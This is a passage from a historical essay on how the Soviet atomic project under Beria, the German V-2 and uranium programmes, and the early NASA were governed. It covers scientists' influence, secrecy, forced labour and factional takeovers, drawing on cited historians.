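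A new First Main Directorate, under the Special Committee, ran the laboratories, mines and factories. Its head, Boris Vannikov, gave up his post as munitions commissar to take the job. The committee decided for itself how much money, labour and material the Directorate needed, and the planning agency then entered the sums in the national budget as "Special Expenditures". Unlike other state bodies, the Directorate did not have to register its staff with the finance authorities.

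The edict also denied every outside organisation and individual "any right whatsoever to interfere" in the Directorate's work, or to ask for information about it, without special permission from the war cabinet. Officials applied the rule to the edict itself, sending the full text to five leaders but only the clause on money to the finance commissar, Arseny Zverev. General Groves had hidden his spending from a legislature that could have refused it. The Soviet Union had no such legislature, so the secrecy mainly hid the project from other parts of the government.

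The last clause required Beria to organise foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs, and gave him authority over all such work, including that of military intelligence. This concentration of power was unusual, because a ruler who doubts a manager's reports can normally check them with his spies, but Beria ran both the project and the intelligence work.

Stalin kept the final say. The committee had to send him its work plan for approval, along with any matter that needed a government decision. After the war cabinet was dissolved in September 1945, the committee formally belonged to the Council of People's Commissars, the Soviet government. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov write in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* that in reality it was an independent body directly under Stalin. The committee met more than 140 times in nearly eight years.

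Beria gave up the interior ministry in January 1946, though Kozhevnikov (1991) says in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* that Beria left loyal men in charge of the police. For most of the project's first eight years, he therefore supervised the bomb without formally running the police. He held both posts again only after Stalin died.

### A closed town built by the interior ministry

In April 1946 the government set up a weapons laboratory, Design Bureau No. 11 (KB-11), at Sarov, a settlement about 400 kilometres east of Moscow. The name Sarov then disappeared from published maps. *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946) called the bomb a "jet engine" and its explosive "fuel", and took up to 100 square kilometres of a nature reserve for the laboratory. It gave the minister of state security two weeks to produce a plan for guarding the site. It also required Kurchatov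 and the two heads of KB-11, the manager Pavel Zernov and the physicist Yuli Khariton, to report to the Special Committee every month.

The interior ministry built the laboratory, using prisoners from its labour camps for much of the work. The ministry could start building without approved designs or cost estimates, and the state paid the actual cost. Only Vannikov himself could see KB-11's accounts. These terms resemble the cost-plus contracts that Vannevar Bush arranged for American companies, but the Soviet builders could also conscript workers. Kozhevnikov points out that Beria could assign any number of the camps' millions of prisoners to the project.

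The police also ran prison laboratories, known as *sharashki*, where arrested scientists and engineers worked under guard in return for better food and some hope of early release. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev both worked in one during the war. The atomic project's best-known example was Laboratory B, at Sungul in the Urals, where Soviet prisoners worked alongside German specialists. One of the prisoners was the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, who studied the effects of radiation and had been arrested by the police in Berlin in 1945. But Kurchatov, Khariton and the other leading bomb designers were not prisoners, so the *sharashki* were a minor part of the scientific effort. Forced labour mattered much more in construction and mining.

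The scientists at KB-11 lived well by the standards of a country short of food. Their salaries rose by 75 to 100 per cent while they worked there. They received three meals a day when most people still depended on ration cards, and kept the right to their old flats. The government also assigned the laboratory 1,000 metres of silk cloth, aircraft and $5,000 for foreign books and journals.

### Stalin's promises and Beria's checks

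On 25 January 1946 Stalin met Kurchatov for about an hour, with Beria and Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov present. Kurchatov (1946) wrote in *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov* that Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale", quickly and crudely, without looking for cheap methods. Stalin thought Soviet scientists were too modest to notice how badly they lived. He said the state had suffered greatly but could still let several thousand people live "better than very well", with their own cars and country houses.

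Part of the same conversation was more threatening. Someone asked about Kapitsa and three other leading physicists, and Kurchatov noted misgivings about whom they were working for and whether their work benefited the motherland. He did not write down who had raised these doubts.

Physicists later told a story that after the first successful test, Beria's staff supposedly based the honours on a list of punishments for failure. A man who would have been shot became a Hero of Socialist Labour, and one who would have got a long prison term received the Order of Lenin. The story may well be invented, but it reflects how the participants understood their position.

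Fear and privilege gave scientists good reasons to succeed, but Beria still had to check whether their reports were true. He had two ways of doing so. According to Kozhevnikov, the project's managers gave similar tasks to separate groups and compared the results. Beria also had documents that Soviet spies had obtained from Los Alamos. Kurchatov could read them but most of his colleagues could not, so Kurchatov could check their calculations against American figures without telling them where the figures came from.

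In 1946 the project's leaders decided to copy the American designs as closely as possible. Goncharov and colleagues insist that this did not make the scientific work unnecessary, because the physicists verified the design with their own experiments and calculations before testing it. They had good reason to check, since they could hardly have blamed a failure on a foreign document. The June 1946 resolution set a deadline of 1 January 1948 for having the plutonium bomb ready to test. The physicists tested it on 29 August 1949, twenty months late, but Kurchatov kept his job, so Stalin evidently tolerated delay from people he needed.

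Stolen documents helped less once the scientists went beyond what the spies had obtained. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb used a design by Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist who joined the thermonuclear work in 1948. Beria had no American version to compare it with, so he had to rely more on the scientists' judgement.

### Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

Kapitsa was the one member of the Special Committee who openly challenged Beria. He had spent thirteen years in Cambridge with the physicist Ernest Rutherford when, during a visit home in 1934, the Soviet government refused to let him go back. Before the war he had invented a better way of producing liquid oxygen, and from 1943 he headed a new government department that put it to industrial use. He often wrote to Stalin, who rarely answered.

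On 3 October 1945 Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was rude to scientists, and argued that the state would eventually have to give scientists the standing that church patriarchs had once held beside the emperor. He wrote again on 25 November, saying that Beria held the conductor's baton but that a conductor should "not only wave the baton, but also understand the score". Kapitsa proposed that administrators' orders should need a scientist's signature, much as political commissars had countersigned the orders of Soviet commanders. If Stalin did not agree, Kapitsa wanted to leave the project.

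Kozhevnikov reads these letters as showing that Kapitsa wanted more control over the project, though many people later took them as a moral refusal to build the bomb. Kapitsa wrote that he felt responsible for the whole enterprise and had "no power to do things my way". He wanted one cheap and direct route to the bomb, while Kurchatov was pursuing several at once. His remark that the state should choose leaders for what they had done, not for what they promised, was probably aimed at Kurchatov, whom few people then considered a first-rate physicist.

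Kapitsa's proposed signature rule would have given scientists a formal veto over a police chief, far more than Leo Szilard ever asked of an American president. Stalin ignored the proposal and released Kapitsa from the project in December 1945. A month later, Stalin told Kurchatov not to look for cheap methods, which was nearly the opposite of Kapitsa's advice.

Kapitsa kept his oxygen post for a while. In April 1946 Stalin sent him a friendly note that mentioned a possible meeting, and Kapitsa's former assistant, Pavel Rubinin, thinks the note prompted Beria to act. A state commission had just reported favourably on Kapitsa's latest machine, but the government ordered a wider review and added three engineers whom Kapitsa regarded as opponents. The new report was hostile, and in August Kapitsa lost both his oxygen post and his research institute. Kozhevnikov has only circumstantial evidence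 that Beria arranged this.

Kapitsa spent the next seven years doing small experiments at his country house. He kept a university post until January 1950, and seems to have lost it because he missed the celebrations for Stalin's seventieth birthday. According to a much-repeated story that Kapitsa heard from a general, Beria asked for permission to arrest him, and Stalin replied that he would dismiss Kapitsa but that Beria must not touch him. No document confirms the story, but it fits Stalin's habit of keeping his subordinates' critics available, and Kozhevnikov notes that Beria's rivals could also have used Kapitsa against Beria. Kapitsa's caution also helped protect him, because he criticised the management of science but not general politics.

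Kapitsa probably owed his life to Stalin personally rather than to his value to the project, which did not need him after 1945. In July 1953, less than a month after Beria's arrest, he wrote to Malenkov asking for his old status back, and by 1955 he was again running his institute.

### Did the bomb protect Soviet physics?

After the war, the government tried to cut Soviet science off from the rest of the world. A decree of June 1947 made discoveries and research in every field state secrets until the work was finished and officials had approved its publication. Bukharin and Karpyuk report in *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period* that the rule covered even classical philology, and that students' theses on aerodynamics were secret. In the United States, the Restricted Data rules started from a similar presumption of secrecy, but applied only to atomic energy.

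Some scientists resisted quietly. Sergei Vavilov, a physicist and president of the Academy of Sciences, wrote to Stalin in 1948 that the restrictions were harming physics, and suggested rules for deciding what researchers could publish. Institutes in the humanities eventually won the right to decide which works needed a secrecy check.

The ideological campaigns were more dangerous. In August 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's support, had Soviet genetics condemned as a false science. Physicists then began preparing a conference of their own for March 1949. Kozhevnikov describes the conference as a revolt by university physicists, especially in Moscow, against the Academy's dominance of their field. The organisers expected speakers to attack Kapitsa and other prominent people for philosophical errors and servility to the West. Vavilov's first draft of the main speech named no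 Soviet physicist, but the organising committee pressed him to make it harsher.

The conference never took place. In the best-known account, Beria asked Kurchatov whether relativity and quantum mechanics were "idealist" theories that the country should abandon. Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on them, so rejecting them would mean rejecting the bomb. In some versions, other physicists also appealed to Beria, who took the matter to Stalin. Stalin supposedly agreed to leave the physicists in peace because he could always shoot them later.

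The cancellation is well attested, but the accounts of the conversations are recollections recorded years later. Kozhevnikov, who worked with the conference's papers, says only that the meeting was dropped "probably through the intervention of Kurchatov". The timing supports this, since the first bomb test was five months away and Stalin is unlikely to have wanted his bomb designers to spend the spring denouncing one another. But the Academy's physicists had other influential friends, and the surviving evidence does not rule out a more ordinary reason.

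If the story is true, it is the best example in the Soviet case of scientists using their work on a weapon to change a decision outside their programme. But the physicists only stopped an attack on their own field, and they could do so because Stalin wanted the bomb they were making. Genetics, which he did not need for a weapon, remained condemned until the 1960s.

### Beria's arrest

When Stalin died on 5 March 1953, Malenkov became premier. Beria became one of his first deputies and took over an interior ministry that now included all of the secret police. He also still chaired the Special Committee. He therefore controlled the atomic project, a large armed force and files on his colleagues at a time when Stalin had no settled successor. That spring, Beria was better placed than any other programme manager in a major power has been to use his position to take over the state.

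Beria's colleagues arrested him on 26 June. Joseph Torigian, in *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, finds that policy mattered little in his defeat. Beria had freed doctors whom Stalin had imprisoned on invented charges, forbidden torture and proposed promoting more non-Russians in the republics, and the other leaders had mostly agreed with these measures. They were more concerned about his police, who gave him information nobody else had and might hold compromising material on any of them. Older leaders also resented his lack of respect for their seniority.

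The atomic project added to this fear. Pavel Sudoplatov, a senior secret police officer, thought Beria was removed mainly because of the prestige he had gained from the project. Torigian also quotes the historian David Holloway, who said there was some anxiety that Beria might use the bomb, or threaten to, in a coup. But Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning one.

Nikita Khrushchev, Malenkov, Molotov and the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, could not simply vote Beria out of office, because his men guarded the Kremlin. They recruited army officers, who hid near the room where the Presidium, the party's ruling body, was meeting. At Malenkov's signal the officers came in and seized Beria. Several members of the Presidium seem not to have expected the arrest. Malenkov's draft speech proposed only to remove Beria from his senior posts and put him in charge of the oil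 industry.

Beria's supporters had no chance to rescue him. The conspirators had sent his ally, the commander of the Moscow military region, to an exercise outside the city. Around midnight, soldiers replaced the guards at the building where Beria was being held, and two tank divisions moved into Moscow. The army then kept him in an underground bunker so that he could not reach his own forces. In *Letter from Beria to Malenkov, 1 July 1953*, he addressed the premier as "Dear Georgii" and admitted behaving inexcusably towards him. He never got to answer the charges before the Central Committee. He was shot after a secret six-day trial in December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Paper Details 1953 Arrest of Beria*.

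In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general planning a coup must weigh his chance of beating the ruler's defences. Beria had armed men, but the regular army had more and hated him. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who helped arrest Beria, believed that Beria had once tried to have him arrested. The atomic bomb was of little use in protecting Beria from the few officers waiting in the next room to arrest him.

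### The hydrogen bomb charge

The Presidium abolished the Special Committee on the day of Beria's arrest. The First Main Directorate became part of a new ministry under the tank engineer Vyacheslav Malyshev, called the Ministry of Medium Machine Building to conceal its purpose. The new leaders did not fully know what they had taken over. The CPSU Central Committee's *Beria is Condemned* (1953), part of the minutes of a July meeting of the full committee, records the party official Nikolai Shatalin describing how he searched the safes in Beria's office for the Directorate's papers, and then reading out a list of women's underwear he had found there.

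At the same meeting, according to the record cited by Torigian, Malenkov accused Beria of having single-handedly ordered preparations for the first hydrogen bomb test. Zavenyagin, who had worked under Beria for years, supported the charge. He said officials had drafted a government decision on the test for Malenkov to sign, but Beria had crossed out Malenkov's name and signed it himself.

Something like this probably happened. The 1945 edict required the Special Committee to take government decisions to Stalin, so after his death they should have gone to Malenkov as premier. A surviving draft of the 1953 test programme is written as a decision of the Council of Ministers, which Malenkov headed. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Malenkov had known nothing about the thermonuclear work before Beria's arrest, because Beria's circle kept the information to itself.

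But every witness at the meeting had a reason to blame Beria, who was not there to reply. Zavenyagin especially needed to distance himself from his former chief. Malenkov had been a founding member of the Special Committee, and Bulganin said he was still a member in 1953, so it would be surprising if both had been completely ignorant. Some of the related accusations were careless. Vasily Makhnev, another original member, claimed that Beria had taken decisions on KB-11 without the government's knowledge. If he meant the founding of the laboratory, he was wrong, because the resolution that set it up carries Stalin's name as head of the government.

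The Central Committee's final resolution, translated in Marxistarkiv's *Sovjetiska partiledningen om utrensningen av Berija*, accused Beria of spying on party leaders, putting the police above the party, obstructing agriculture and wanting to abandon socialism in East Germany. It did not mention the hydrogen bomb, perhaps only because the test was too secret for a document that would go to party branches across the country. The leaders had no objection to the test itself. On 9 August, Gascoigne (1953) reported to London in *Telegram from British Ambassador to the Soviet Union, A. Gascoigne* that Malenkov had announced the end of the American monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its device three days later.

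Beria probably did bypass Malenkov. That would show that he treated the project as his own, but not that he meant to use it to seize power. Political capture would require him to have used his control of the programme to get a decision outside it, and only one incident in the accusations comes close. In the CPSU Central Committee's *Transcript of the CPSU CC Plenum Meetings Regarding Beria's Views* (1953), Bulganin said that Beria had delayed a session of the Special Committee for an hour to argue with him about East Germany, and had threatened that certain ministers would lose their posts. The threat was credible because Beria controlled the police, and Bulganin did not say that Beria had mentioned the bomb.

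The dispute over Germany makes it less likely that Beria was acting for the project. Zavenyagin told the same meeting that East Germany produced a great deal of uranium, and complained that Beria had not mentioned this to the Central Committee. If Beria really wanted to give up East Germany, he was willing to risk one of the programme's main sources of uranium. Torigian, however, doubts that Beria's position differed much from Molotov's.

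Beria was powerful before he became involved in atomic energy. The project increased his prestige and gave him more secrets to keep, which made his colleagues more anxious to remove him. They did so within four months of Stalin's death and replaced the Special Committee at the same time. This was close to a faction takeover, though the bomb was only part of what they were fighting over. Makhnev urged them to give the armed forces a larger role in atomic affairs, because Beria had tried to keep the military away from the weapon.

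### Sakharov and nuclear testing

The end of Beria's rule made it safer for scientists to speak, and Sakharov soon tested how much influence they had. He had designed the device that the Soviet Union exploded in August 1953, and the state had made him a Hero of Socialist Labour three times by 1962.

In his memoirs, Sakharov describes a banquet after a successful hydrogen bomb test in November 1955. He proposed a toast that their devices would always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the senior officer present, answered with a crude joke, which Sakharov took as a warning. Its point was that scientists should make the weapon powerful and leave the aiming to others.

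Sakharov then became concerned about radioactive fallout, which he calculated would eventually harm many thousands of people for each large explosion in the atmosphere. In 1958 Khrushchev, by then the Soviet leader, decided to resume testing after a pause of several months. Sakharov persuaded Kurchatov, the head of the bomb project, to fly to the Crimea and ask Khrushchev to wait, but Khrushchev refused. Eisenhower's scientists had more success that year, but he was already considering a test ban.

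Sakharov tried again in July 1961, when Khrushchev told a meeting of atomic scientists that tests would resume that autumn after a longer pause. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would mainly help the United States. At dinner Khrushchev replied in front of everyone that Sakharov was a good scientist but should leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work on the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October.

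Sakharov's worst defeat came in September 1962. The country's two weapons laboratories had prepared similar devices, and he believed that testing both would cause many deaths for almost no benefit. He appealed to Efim Slavsky, the minister of medium machine building, and then telephoned Khrushchev, but the second test went ahead. That year he also passed on to Slavsky a colleague's suggestion for a treaty banning all tests except those underground, and he later thought that this might have contributed to the agreement of 1963. But the idea was not new, and Khrushchev had his own reasons for wanting a treaty.

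In 1968 Sakharov's essay on disarmament and intellectual freedom appeared abroad, and the ministry barred him from secret work. In January 1980, after he had criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. Kapitsa did not share Sakharov's political opinions, but that November he wrote to Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, asking him to let Sakharov continue his work in physics.

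## The German rocket programme and its takeover by the SS

Stalin gave Beria the Soviet bomb project outright, but Heinrich Himmler, Beria's nearest German counterpart, had to take the rocket programme from the army, which had been building it for more than ten years. Himmler led the SS, the Nazi party's armed organisation, which also ran the concentration camps and the secret police. The rocket was a ballistic missile that its builders called the A-4 and Nazi propagandists later renamed the V-2.

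### Army Ordnance and Peenemünde

Army Ordnance, the office that developed and bought the German army's weapons, began studying rockets in 1929. Karl Becker, who led the work, wanted a missile that could outrange heavy guns. In 1932 his officers recruited Wernher von Braun, a twenty-year-old engineering student, from an amateur rocket club and arranged for him to write a secret doctoral thesis on liquid-fuelled rockets. Walter Dornberger, an artillery captain, took charge of the rocket group.

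The Army usually relied on industry to develop its weapons. Dornberger (1963), in *The German V-2*, writes that the Army developed the rocket itself because no competent company was interested and because it could protect a secret better on its own property. In May 1937 the group moved to Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, where the Army and the air force (the Luftwaffe) had built neighbouring research stations. The Army's station eventually cost 300 million marks and employed about 17,000 people. A single military commander was in charge, with von Braun as technical director and civilians heading all the departments.

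The engineers largely set their own goals. Dornberger writes that between 1932 and 1945 his superiors never gave the group a written requirement for a weapon. In January 1936 Becker told him he would have to prove the rocket's military value to get more money, so Dornberger drew up the specification himself. He started from the Paris Gun, which had shelled the city in 1918, and asked for twice its range and a hundred times as much explosive.

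The generals who approved this were also mostly old artillerymen. In *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, the historian Michael Neufeld thinks they should have seen from the start that small numbers of missiles with ordinary explosives could never justify the effort. But they judged the weapon largely by the claims of the people who wanted to build it.

### Hitler's changing priorities

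Dornberger later claimed that Hitler took no interest in the rocket until July 1943, because he had dreamt that it would never be fired against England. Neufeld, who worked from the programme's surviving files, found no evidence for the dream except Dornberger's recollection, and shows that Hitler had backed the missile well before July 1943.

When the war began, the Army still thought it could set its own priorities. On 5 September 1939 its commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, declared the rocket project particularly urgent without consulting Hitler. In return, Dornberger had to have the missile ready by September 1941, two years earlier than planned. In November 1939, during an ammunition shortage, Hitler cut Peenemünde's steel quota from 6,000 to 2,000 tonnes a month. In July 1940 a new priority list left the project out, until officials got it back in under the heading "munitions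 in short supply".

These setbacks mainly delayed a factory that Army Ordnance had started building before the missile had flown, and Hitler reasonably asked why it was needed so soon. Neufeld estimates that the setbacks delayed the missile by a few months at most. Competition from the many other weapons with a top priority rating may have added a few more months. He attributes most of the delay to the difficulty of the engineering.

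Hitler became much keener on the missile in August 1941. The Luftwaffe had failed to defeat Britain, and Dornberger was now presenting the missile as a way to break civilian morale. Hitler called it revolutionary and said that Germany would have to make hundreds of thousands a year. Planners soon worked out that this would take the country's entire aircraft industry. They eventually settled on 5,000 a year, and nobody told Hitler.

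After two failed launches, a missile flew 190 kilometres on 3 October 1942, and Hitler approved production that December. In June 1943 the armaments ministry under Albert Speer, a long-standing ally of the programme, ranked the missile above all other weapons.

### How the SS moved in

In 1940, Himmler had put indirect pressure on von Braun to become an SS officer. In an interview for the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld says that Dornberger advised von Braun not to make trouble by refusing, because the programme was having difficulties with Hitler. Von Braun accepted. He had already joined the Nazi party in 1937, also under pressure.

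Himmler first visited Peenemünde on 11 December 1942. Neufeld found that within two months Dornberger had twice tried to use Himmler's influence to get another meeting with Hitler, although he later complained loudly in his memoirs about SS interference. Himmler soon used an unsubstantiated accusation of anti-Nazi activity against Peenemünde's commander, Colonel Leo Zanssen, and the Army temporarily removed him.

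The programme's need for workers gave the SS much more power over it. In April 1943 Arthur Rudolph, the chief production engineer, saw camp prisoners at work in an aircraft factory and recommended using prisoners at Peenemünde. The first arrived on 17 June, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Engineers*. Dornberger and the managers of the Peenemünde factory willingly adopted the idea. Neufeld concludes from the documents that the SS did not force prisoner labour on the programme.

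British bombers attacked Peenemünde on the night of 17 August 1943. Hitler and Himmler then moved missile assembly to tunnels near Nordhausen, in central Germany. The armaments ministry and the SS ran the new factory, the Mittelwerk, together, and the SS supplied prisoners from a new camp called Dora. The Army still placed the orders and kept control of development, but it lost the manufacturing plant it had spent years trying to build.

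In March 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested von Braun, his brother and two other leading engineers. The engineers had apparently said while drunk at a party that Germany would probably lose the war and that their real task was to build a spaceship. Dornberger and Speer got them released. Dornberger writes that they persuaded Hitler that the programme could not do without the engineers.

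The Army and Speer's ministry also disputed who should own Peenemünde. In 1943 a committee from the ministry tried to sell the production plant to the electrical firm AEG and then to turn the whole Army establishment into a company, but the Army stopped it. In the summer of 1944 the development works did become a state-owned company, Elektromechanische Werke, under a manager from Siemens. This probably made it harder for the SS to absorb the engineers, though it also took them out of the Army's direct control.

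By then the Army could not resist. After a group of officers tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, Himmler took command of the army at home, including Army Ordnance. He put the V-2 under Hans Kammler, an SS general and civil engineer who had overseen the building of concentration camps, including Auschwitz. When the attacks on London began that September, Kammler also commanded the launching units. Dornberger and von Braun worked under him until the end of the war.

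The SS, a faction within the regime, took over the programme only partly, because Speer's ministry kept a share of production. The takeover did not weaken Hitler, who had approved the main steps. Himmler gained little political power from the missile, which carried a one-tonne conventional warhead and came into use when Germany was already losing.

### Missiles made and prisoners killed

Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) report in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that the Mittelwerk produced more than 600 missiles a month. Dornberger counts 3,745 launches between September 1944 and March 1945, including 580 for testing and training. Neufeld estimates that the programme cost around two billion marks and killed about 5,000 Allied civilians and soldiers.

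Dora began with 107 prisoners on 28 August 1943 and held more than 10,000 by the end of the year, according to Memorial Museums' *KZ Gedenkstätte Mittelbau Dora*. At first the prisoners lived in the cold, dusty tunnels they were turning into a factory. Almost 2,900 died there between October 1943 and March 1944, and the SS sent another 3,000, who were too weak to work, to other camps.

Dora later became the centre of a system of up to 40 camps called Mittelbau. Bildung NS-Zwangsarbeit's *Mittelbau-Dora Memorial* estimates that more than 60,000 prisoners passed through it and that about one in three died. Neufeld puts the deaths at up to 25,000. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*, drawing on the historian Jens-Christian Wagner, notes that most prisoners were building tunnels and other facilities, many of which never produced a weapon. Popp and colleagues therefore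 overcount when they treat all 60,000 as workers on the V-2. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of the deaths to V-2 production, about twice the number of people killed by V-2 attacks.

### What the engineers knew and accepted

Peenemünde's engineers helped plan the use of forced labour, although after the war they described Peenemünde as a purely technical enterprise and blamed the forced labour on Hitler, Himmler and the SS. Rudolph recommended using camp prisoners in April 1943, and a staff meeting chaired by von Braun on 25 August 1943 recommended building the missiles underground with camp labour. Engineers also adapted the missile's design so that prisoners could assemble it. At the Mittelwerk, where Rudolph was in charge of production, a memo of June 1944 required staff to report suspected saboteurs to the SS, which hanged some of them.

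*Wernher von Braun and Concentration Camp Labor* (Stuhlinger and Neufeld, 2003) reproduces in full the most incriminating document about von Braun, a letter he sent to a Mittelwerk manager on 15 August 1944. He wrote that he had gone to the Buchenwald concentration camp to look for prisoners with technical skills and had arranged their transfer with the commandant. He also asked for privileges for Charles Sadron, a captured French physicist, so that Sadron would be more willing to work independently.

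Ernst Stuhlinger, a physicist who worked with von Braun for decades, says von Braun was trying to help Sadron and a few others by getting them moved to Peenemünde. Sadron himself wrote in 1947 that von Braun was almost generous to him and offered him a place in his laboratory, which Sadron refused. Neufeld calls Sadron's account the best evidence in von Braun's favour. But von Braun's letter mentions only a workshop in the tunnels, and the prisoners would have been under SS control wherever they worked. Neufeld thinks von Braun may have meant well and still shared responsibility for the crime.

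Fear partly excuses von Braun's conduct. By August 1944 the Gestapo had jailed him once, and he knew what the SS could do to him. But the engineers had asked for prisoners in the spring of 1943, a year before the arrests, when their main worry was a shortage of workers. Neufeld concedes in Air & Space's *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know, and When Did He Know It?* that von Braun could probably have done little for the prisoners once they were in the tunnels. Yet he saw the conditions there and went on working with total commitment. He expressed some remorse in letters in the 1960s and 1970s, when he was already famous for building American rockets.

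The engineers had considerable influence over the programme but almost none over the state. Dornberger won support by promising unrealistic deadlines and by warning of a missile race with the United States, for which he had no good intelligence. The programme's eventual priority over all other weapons affected the rest of the war economy, but Hitler and Speer wanted the missile themselves, so this falls short of political capture. The engineers' expertise did not prevent von Braun's arrest, though it got him out of prison, and it gave him no say in Kammler's appointment.

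### The uranium project

Army Ordnance also ran Germany's work on nuclear fission for more than two years. Abraham Esau, head of physics at the civilian Reich Research Council, had gathered a group of scientists in April 1939. Within days of the outbreak of war, Ordnance ordered Esau's group to stop and seized its uranium oxide, according to *Piles of piles* (2020).

Army Ordnance never built a central research site for uranium like the one it built for rockets at Peenemünde. It appointed Kurt Diebner, a physicist on the lowest civil-service grade for academics, to administer the project, while most of the scientists stayed in their own institutes. Werner Heisenberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for helping to found quantum mechanics, worked on reactors in Leipzig and later Berlin. Paul Harteck tried to separate uranium isotopes in Hamburg, and Walther Bothe measured the properties of graphite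 in Heidelberg.

In December 1941, with the army struggling in Russia, Ordnance's head of research told the institutes that their nuclear work could continue only if it was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future. The Army then decided to cut its funding and return the project to the Reich Research Council. In June 1942 Speer offered to support a small reactor as a possible power source. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole wartime project, one two-hundredth of the cost of the V-2.

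### Why Germany did not build an atomic bomb

The most often mentioned scientific error is Bothe's measurement of graphite, which Ord and many others consider wrong. Popp and colleagues say more recent findings show that it was correct. German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite, so heavy water was the right choice. They point instead to a gap in the theory. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, wrote a short memorandum explaining how a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 could work. Nobody in Germany produced anything similar. Heisenberg gave the subject half a page in a 42-page report on reactors. In August 1945, secret British recordings of him and nine other captured scientists showed that he had never properly calculated how much uranium a bomb needed.

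Cost is a good explanation for the decision of 1942. Walker (2024), in *Selling Uranium*, finds that officials evaluated the research that winter and concluded that Germany could not make a bomb in time to affect the war. Popp and colleagues agree that a uranium bomb was out of reach, but think a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if a large, coordinated effort had started by mid-1940. Germany had just defeated France then and seemed not to need a new weapon. Cost can't have decided the matter in 1940, because no one had worked out what a bomb would require.

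Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of the uranium project's failure. But the rocket programme belonged to the same office and suffered from the same rivalries. Neufeld argues that the confusion helped it survive, because its managers could get round one authority by appealing to another. Dornberger could take his case to the commander-in-chief, whereas Diebner had no comparable patron. Becker, a trained chemist, might have become one, but he killed himself in April 1940 after a quarrel over ammunition. His successor, Emil Leeb, strongly supported the rocket and did little for the uranium project.

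Some of the scientists and their defenders later suggested that they had been reluctant to give Hitler a bomb. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), a sympathetic account, says Heisenberg was happy with the outcome in 1942 because it spared him from choosing between joining a bomb project and risking his life by refusing. He also helped block a plan to bring a cyclotron from occupied Copenhagen to Germany, where physicists could have used it to study plutonium. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, however, describes theoretical physicists as eager to prove themselves useful after Nazi critics had mocked them for "Jewish speculations".

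Walker thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree because several of the scientists found time to publish on cosmic rays and other unrelated subjects, but they decline to say whether this was out of conscience or lack of interest. Heisenberg may have been genuinely relieved in 1942, but no one had ordered him to build a bomb, so he never had to refuse.

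## NASA and Apollo: a large programme under a civilian agency

Wernher von Braun, who had built rockets for the German army, worked for the US Army in the 1950s, building rockets with more than a hundred of his German colleagues at Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama. In 1960 the group transferred to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), a new civilian agency. Nine years later, the group's largest rocket launched the first astronauts to land on the Moon.

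### Why Eisenhower chose a civilian agency

The idea of keeping American satellites civilian grew out of plans for spy satellites. In 1955 a panel under James Killian was studying how to get warning of a surprise Soviet attack. Satellites that could photograph the Soviet Union were still years away, and nobody knew whether a country could legally fly one over another's territory. According to Day's *Invitation to Struggle* (1996), the panel recommended launching a small scientific satellite first, to set a precedent for the spy satellites. Officials chose Vanguard, a Navy research rocket, over the Army's rocket, partly because the Army's had obvious military ties.

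Sputnik embarrassed the United States in October 1957, and a Vanguard rocket blew up on live television that December. Von Braun's group, which by then had permission to attempt a launch, put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958. Meanwhile, the armed services were competing to claim space for themselves. The Air Force set up a Directorate of Astronautics, but its civilian superiors revoked the order three days later.

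Eisenhower first chose to put all space work under a new office in the Defense Department, the Advanced Research Projects Agency. On 4 February 1958 he told Republican leaders that he saw no need for a civilian agency, which would only duplicate military work. Killian doubted that the military would look after the interests of civilian scientists, and Vice President Nixon argued that a separate civilian programme would do more for the country's standing abroad. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* also records Killian warning of "great pressure in the Congress". Goodpaster (1958) noted in *Eisenhower and Advisers Plan a Civilian Space Agency* that by 5 March Killian was recommending an agency built around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian body that had studied aircraft since 1915. Eisenhower accepted the recommendation.

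In April, Eisenhower (1958) explained publicly in *Special Message to the Congress Relative to Space Science and Exploration* that the work needed the full cooperation of scientists at home and abroad, and that a civilian setting would emphasise the country's peaceful purposes. He probably meant it, but he had other reasons too. Day thinks he had become convinced that the services cared more about gaining bureaucratic territory than about their missions. He had also just given the most urgent spy satellite, CORONA, to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), so a civilian space agency would not have to run it.

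### What the Space Act divided

The National Aeronautics and Space Act, which Eisenhower signed on 29 July 1958, put a civilian agency in charge of the country's aeronautical and space activities. The Defense Department kept those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or defence. This boundary was vague because almost any large rocket could serve both civilian and military purposes. The Act left the president to decide which agency would be responsible for each project.

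NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958) put a single administrator in charge of the agency, under the president's direction. This chain of command was much shorter than the Atomic Energy Commission's. The administrator and his deputy had to come from civilian life, but military officers could still work at NASA if their service lent them and the president approved the arrangement.

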